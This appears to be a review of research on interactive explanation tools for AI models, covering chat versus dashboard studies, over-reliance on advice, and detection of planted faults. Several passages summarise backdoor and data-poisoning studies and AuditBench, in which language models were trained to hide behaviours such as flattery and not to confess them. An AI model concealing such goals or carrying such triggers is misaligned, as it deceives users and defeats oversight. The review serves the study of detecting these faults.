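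Those smallest changes cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 from 74% to 0.2%, so an attacker would not need changes that people notice. The survey was also easier than real inspection in one respect, because it mixed each original photograph with its four altered versions.

Poisoned images can be just as hard to spot. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been told what triggers typically look like did no better than chance at picking one poisoned image out of five.

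Neither test gave people explanations, so the results provide a baseline for tools like i-Algebra but don't evaluate them. They suggest that a group shown only the images would do badly on subtle alterations, so a good explanation could help a lot.

### Finding planted triggers with explanations

Explanations have helped people more when they had to work out what the trigger looks like. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) planted 16 triggers in an image classifier and kept four secret. The other 12 were small patches such as a smiley face, visual styles such as jaguar fur, or ordinary objects such as a fork. For each of these 12, competitors supplied ten pictures or captions meant to reveal the trigger, and 100 people tried to pick it from eight options.

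Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method reached 49%, and one competition entry beat that. Across the earlier tests and the competition, several methods helped people identify all the patches and objects, but styles remained hard to identify. Two teams in the competition also worked out all four secret triggers, which were everyday objects such as a spoon and a carrot.

One of these teams used TextCAVs, which measures how sensitive a class is to any concept the user names. This suits interactive work because an expert can test each idea as it comes up. In the competition, however, software generated the list of concepts and showed people the five whose effect differed most from their effect in a clean model. The competition therefore did not test whether an expert's own questions would have worked better.

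The task was easier than a real investigation because people knew that a trigger existed and had its name in front of them. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, also restricts it to triggers that people can perceive, although it describes imperceptible ones as the most worrying. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case where the user does not know which misleading cue to look for. The three types of explanation they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also wrongly suggest that a model relied on a cue.

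### Agents as investigators

For language models, AI agents now do some of this searching. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit them. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

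| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and texts for the model to continue, written in bulk by another model | 58.0% |
| Chat, and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

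Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful results from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. People using i-Algebra could have the same difficulties, so they might miss a fault even when its queries can reveal it. Agents more capable than Haiku 4.5 now exist and may use the tools better.

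These results and i-Algebra's studies of altered and poisoned images depend on faults that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to ones that arise naturally.

### Automatic tracing

Software can be very good at finding the training data responsible for a model's misbehaviour once someone has seen it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which 5% of a language model's 5,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the planted behaviour, its method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. i-Algebra's workers reached 61% on a set in which more than half the images were poisoned.

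The two tasks differ in their starting point as well as their type of data. A tracing method needs an example of the trigger in action, and the workers had none. An interactive tool might still be useful for finding that first example.

Tracing poisoned data also depends on the attribution method. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) planted triggers in 1% of CIFAR10's training images and tried to trace triggered predictions back to those images. Methods based on influence functions, which the complaint-driven system Rain also uses, did poorly at finding them, while the paper's own method did better.

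### Sharing the work on wrong labels

For ordinary labelling mistakes, the most promising recent approach is to use software to choose which examples people check. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, examined two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Two reviewers found that about 42% of the formulas in each were wrong. A language model then judged the formulas and suggested corrections, and people concentrated on those it flagged as doubtful. With this guidance, people had to review fewer than 20% of the items to bring the datasets to 90% accuracy, compared with more than 76% without it.

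Human checking cannot account for all of that improvement. About 58% of the formulas were right at the start, so correcting 20% of the items by hand would raise accuracy to at most 78%. The rest must come from formulas that the language model rewrote. The approach works because the model rarely rejects a correct formula. It wrongly rejected about 3% of them on one dataset, whereas the filter in the i-Algebra study flagged 15% of clean images.

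*A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) divides the work similarly for handwritten text. An automatic score flags suspicious lines, and people separate the mislabelled lines from correctly labelled ones that are hard to read.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, which complicates comparisons with software. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had one person check the labels of 400 images from two collections without seeing any model's output. On control images with known answers, this person missed 29% of wrong labels but never rejected a right one. The true share of wrong labels is then the observed share divided by 0.71, so if the person found 10%, the real figure would be about 14%. AI judges can miss far more. In one comparison, two models acting together flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that the person had marked as wrong. But a detector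 that found every wrong label would also look worse than it was if researchers scored it against this person's answers, because the labels the person missed would count as false alarms.

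## Whether interaction improves understanding and decisions

Zhang and colleagues measured only whether i-Algebra helped people reach the right answer about an image. People may also like a tool, learn from it how a model works, or learn when to trust the model, but success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, someone who finds a tool clear and pleasant may still accept bad advice. If the model is usually right, people who accept all its advice may make better decisions than before without understanding how it works.

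Most recent studies compare a conversational system with a dashboard or with written guidance. Dashboard users also choose what to look at, so these studies mainly show which form of interaction works better. They provide less evidence on whether interaction works better than a single fixed explanation.

### What users prefer

The most favourable early result comes from TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 machine learning professionals to answer questions about a diabetes model. Everyone used both TalkToModel and a popular open-source dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 82% found TalkToModel easier and 73% said they would be more likely to use it in future. Among the professionals, 85% found it easier, but only 7 of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it. One wrote, "I would almost always rather look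 at the data myself".

Barbu and colleagues compared their Explainability Assistant with the same dashboard, using a decision tree that predicts heart disease. They recruited ten people but discarded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other cheating. The other five, who all had healthcare backgrounds, typically rated the assistant two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but typically rated the two equally for trust and likely future use. The person with the most clinical experience gave both tools the same ratings throughout.

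Barbu and colleagues interviewed three of the five participants, and all three wanted the chat and the dashboard in one tool. One suggested a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another suggested charts inside the chat. Participants valued the chat because its answers covered only the patient they had asked about, and the dashboard because it showed the patient and the whole model together. Five people are too few to establish what clinicians prefer.

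In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) asked 18 computer science undergraduates to rate a web tool for examining a 7-billion-parameter language model. One page shows an attribution heat map, another places the prompt on a three-dimensional map of task types, and another traces the flow of information between features. A second AI model describes each picture in words. The students rated the heat map page lowest. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that users prefer interactive views to static ones, but the heat map is interactive too and the pages show different analyses, so the students may have found some analyses clearer than others.

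### Finding an answer and understanding a model

TalkToModel also helped people answer more questions correctly and in half the time. "Attempted" in the table means the participant gave an answer other than "could not determine".

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions attempted | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: attempts that were right | 66.1% | 91.8% |
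| Professionals: questions attempted | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: attempts that were right | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that healthcare workers got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. This is a large gain, but the questions were about facts that the system could look up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. A user can type that question into TalkToModel and copy the answer without learning how the model uses glucose.

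Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one prediction. To answer them, a user had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. When Barbu and colleagues asked a similar question about one patient, all five participants using the dashboard gave the most important feature for the model as a whole, but four of the five answered correctly with the chat. Both studies used the same dashboard software, so a clearer layout might remove much of the difference between dashboard and chat.

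The chat led to a different mistake. When asked to describe the predictive model, one participant identified it as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the conversation, instead of the decision tree. A doctor who thinks a chatbot made the prediction will struggle to judge the prediction's reliability.

A better way to test understanding is to take the tool away first. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) did this in a study of explainable AI (XAI), *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, in which 42 people forecast bicycle rentals. Everyone saw a model's forecasts, with plots of how much each feature, such as temperature or time of day, added to them. Half could also ask a language model questions, and the others could read a fixed set of questions and answers. Both kinds of help were available only during practice.

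Afterwards, people who had used the chat got 50% of the questions about the model's behaviour right, and those with the fixed answers got 47%. On questions about where the model made large errors, the two groups scored 34% and 31%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Guessing would have scored about 20% and 17%, so both groups had either learned something or could work out some answers from general knowledge.

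Eidt and Feldhus report much higher scores, but the scores were so close together that they hardly distinguished participants. Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, students with intermediate experience 98% and the most experienced 100%. Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the tool reduced the disadvantage of having little experience. However, easy questions would produce the same pattern, and the study had no comparison group. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

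### PatchLens and learning by experiment

Users who can run their own experiments can investigate questions that nobody has prepared an answer to. Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens to make this possible for people outside AI research. In an initial workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used a programming notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. Ten students finished, and nine of them found signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

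The student did not know how to get from this result to a conclusion about the model in general. The group's main obstacle was designing an experiment, more than the logit lens itself. They could write single prompts without much trouble but struggled to plan and carry out a series of them, and one student produced more graphs than they could read. Several students also wanted to intervene in the model to test whether it used what the lens showed.

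PatchLens replaces the code with a grid. Each row is a token of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell shows the word that the logit lens ranks first there. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of another prompt's grid. A third grid then shows the altered run. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time, which keeps the experiment simple but limits each result to a narrow conclusion. Guided lessons start with prompts that the designers have checked, and users can then try their own.

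Lincroft and colleagues tested an early version on ten more philosophy students. Nine completed a standard usability questionnaire, and their average score was 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68. The researchers then moved more of the guidance into the tool.

The main study had 61 participants with no formal background in AI. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that shows how the parts of GPT-2 work and lets users edit its input.

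| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The knowledge test was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, which is consistent with a substantial advantage for Transformer Explainer but almost none for PatchLens. One question depended on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught, and excluding that question reduces the gap from 1.22 to 0.91 questions. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start.

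The test covered how language models produce text, for example that they generate one token at a time. It had no questions on interpreting a patch, so it did not measure whether participants had learned to do that.

The clearest difference was in how many prompts people wrote from scratch. PatchLens users wrote 78 different ones, and Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many of the 78 reused the form of a question from the lessons. For example, one lesson teaches that the model has access only to what is in the prompt by having it complete a sentence about the user's favourite colour, which the user claims to have mentioned earlier. One participant wrote a similar prompt about a favourite kind of pet.

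This difference arises partly because PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. Lincroft and colleagues counted the prompts but did not assess what people concluded from them. PatchLens may therefore have got people to experiment without solving the workshop problem of how to draw a general conclusion.

PatchLens users reported a statistically significant reduction in mental demand compared with Transformer Explainer users. About 35% of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. Transformer Explainer users more often mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge (45%, compared with 10% of PatchLens users). One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and still doubted that it had worked.

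Both tools are interactive, so the study does not test interaction itself. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive pages with static versions of the same material. The interactive pages improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation. For language models, scores fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial.

### Making better decisions

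*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these decision studies, with 306 people recruited online. Each person judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw advice from an XGBoost model and could change their answer. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right on seven of the ten.

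One group saw only the advice. The other four could also use explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that drew attention to the user's own reasons, or an agent built on GPT-4. These four groups had the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and what-if changes to an application.

Average accuracy was 62% without explanations and between 63% and 67% with them, and the differences were not statistically significant. Every group scored below the 70% that people would have reached by accepting all the advice. People spent an average of 22 minutes on the study without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the agent.

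Participants in Kruschel and colleagues' study made better forecasts than the model they were using. Their forecasts were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But the average error was 101 for people who had used the chat and 98 for people with the fixed answers, so conversation had no measurable benefit. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change this much. However, their statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals better with the chat to 15 worse, which leaves more room for doubt.

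People may have beaten the model in one study and not in the other for several reasons. Kruschel and colleagues deliberately trained their model on too little data, and it made mistakes that people could catch with common sense, such as predicting more cycling in strong winds. They told participants that the model was imperfect and gave them 16 practice forecasts with feedback, half of them cases where the model did badly. Participants in the loan study got a tutorial and one practice example. Seeing a model fail may help people more than having a better way to ask for explanations. Neither study tested this, and Kruschel and colleagues had no group without assistance, so the gain could also have come from general knowledge about cycling.

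### Following advice only when it is right

People's accuracy can stay the same even when their use of advice changes a great deal. A loan decision has two possible answers, so when a person's answer differs from the model's, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the answers differ for four applicants and the model's is right for two. Someone who always switches to the model's answer corrects two mistakes and makes two new ones.

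He and colleagues therefore measured two rates separately: how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people whose first answer was right kept it when the advice was wrong. A low second rate indicates over-reliance.

| | Final answers that agreed with the model | Switched to correct advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
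| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chat | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language-model agent | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

People who saw explanations followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. All four explanation groups were significantly worse than the advice-only group at keeping their own right answers, and the agent group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group. Only the scripted chat significantly improved people's ability to switch to correct advice.

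The figures for individuals are rough because the model was wrong about only three applicants, so each person's score in the last column depends on at most three decisions. The agent group was a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, so the drop from 0.57 to 0.29 is better established than the further drop to 0.11.

Nguyen's later paper, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), should not count as a replication of these results, although it appears to confirm them. It reports an experiment in which people reviewed possible cyberattacks on drones with advice only, a dashboard or a language-model chat. In all three conditions, the averages and standard deviations for agreement, switching and both reliance measures match those of He and colleagues to two decimals.

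The test statistics for these measures are identical too, although one set compares three groups and the other five groups with 306 people. Such statistics normally depend on the number of groups and people, so a match would be very surprising even if the two studies had found the same effects. In the accuracy row, the test statistic and standard deviations match, but two of the three averages differ. Nguyen neither cites the loan study nor mentions reusing its data, and the reason for the match is unclear.

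### Why explanations may not help

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. A fluent answer could strengthen that belief. In their data, people who felt the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features were less likely to stick with a correct answer when given wrong advice (correlation −0.29), and were no more accurate overall.

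This is consistent with an illusion of understanding but does not prove one. People who were generally inclined to trust automation also gave higher ratings and kept fewer of their right answers, so their trust may explain part of the pattern. A more direct test would ask people to rate their understanding, explain a prediction in detail, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating would suggest that the first was inflated.

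PatchLens users also showed some signs of overconfidence. They rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did but got 57% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 67%. The difference in ratings could be due to chance.

He and colleagues also report that the agent group scored worst on objective understanding of the features. This measure is hard to interpret because it compares the three features that participants said had influenced their own decision with the model's SHAP ranking. Someone who understood the model perfectly but had good reasons to disagree with it would score badly. On the other measures of understanding, they found no significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted chats, although they write in their abstract that conversation improved understanding.

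The messages to the agent suggest another reason for over-reliance. People sent 1,946, about three per applicant, and some asked whether the agent itself thought the applicant was creditworthy. If an agent relies on the model's prediction to answer such a question, its answer looks like a second opinion but repeats the model's advice.

Kruschel and colleagues offer different explanations for their own result: people may have used the chat too little, the task may have been too easy to raise many questions, or the plots may already have been clear enough. Low use cannot fully explain the loan results, since people in the chat groups spent much longer on the study and still did not decide significantly better. Weak motivation might explain them, because each correct loan decision earned only 5 pence on top of a £4 payment. Kruschel and colleagues, by contrast, paid a bonus of up to £8 for accurate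 forecasts.

### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

One common remedy for over-reliance is to make people answer before they see the advice, so that they have their own judgement to compare with it. In the study by He and colleagues, everyone had to do this, and over-reliance still appeared in all four groups with explanations, so answering first is not enough to prevent it. It may still have helped, but we can't tell from this study because no group saw the advice without answering first. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people engage more thoughtfully with advice and explanations did reduce over-reliance.

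In the chat about the user's own reasons, people made a first decision and then named the three features that had mattered most to them. The chat then encouraged them to compare these with the features the model used. The results did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary scripted chat.

Teaching people about a model's limits has had mixed results. In a study by Chiang and Yin, cited by He and colleagues, a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. In a study by Puppart and Aru, cited by Lincroft and colleagues, a short explanation of how a model works and where it fails did not stop people accepting wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the right ones. A warning that lowers trust in all advice can do as much harm as an explanation that raises it, so studies need to measure both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they ignore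 right advice.

### Missing models and users

Most of this evidence concerns models much simpler than deep networks. Participants in the TalkToModel study, the loan study and Barbu and colleagues' study all worked with decision trees or combinations of them, and the forecasting study used a model designed to be readable. The heart disease tree was at most four levels deep, so a clinician could have read it directly, but no group in that study tried this. Only ELIA and PatchLens involved deep networks, and neither measured decisions or reliance.

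The studies also included few machine learning experts. The 13 professionals who tried TalkToModel answered set questions about someone else's model, and no study followed engineers as they debugged their own. The closest test of expert users with a deep network is the experiment on bird photographs, in which letting people redirect the classifier brought no clear benefit.
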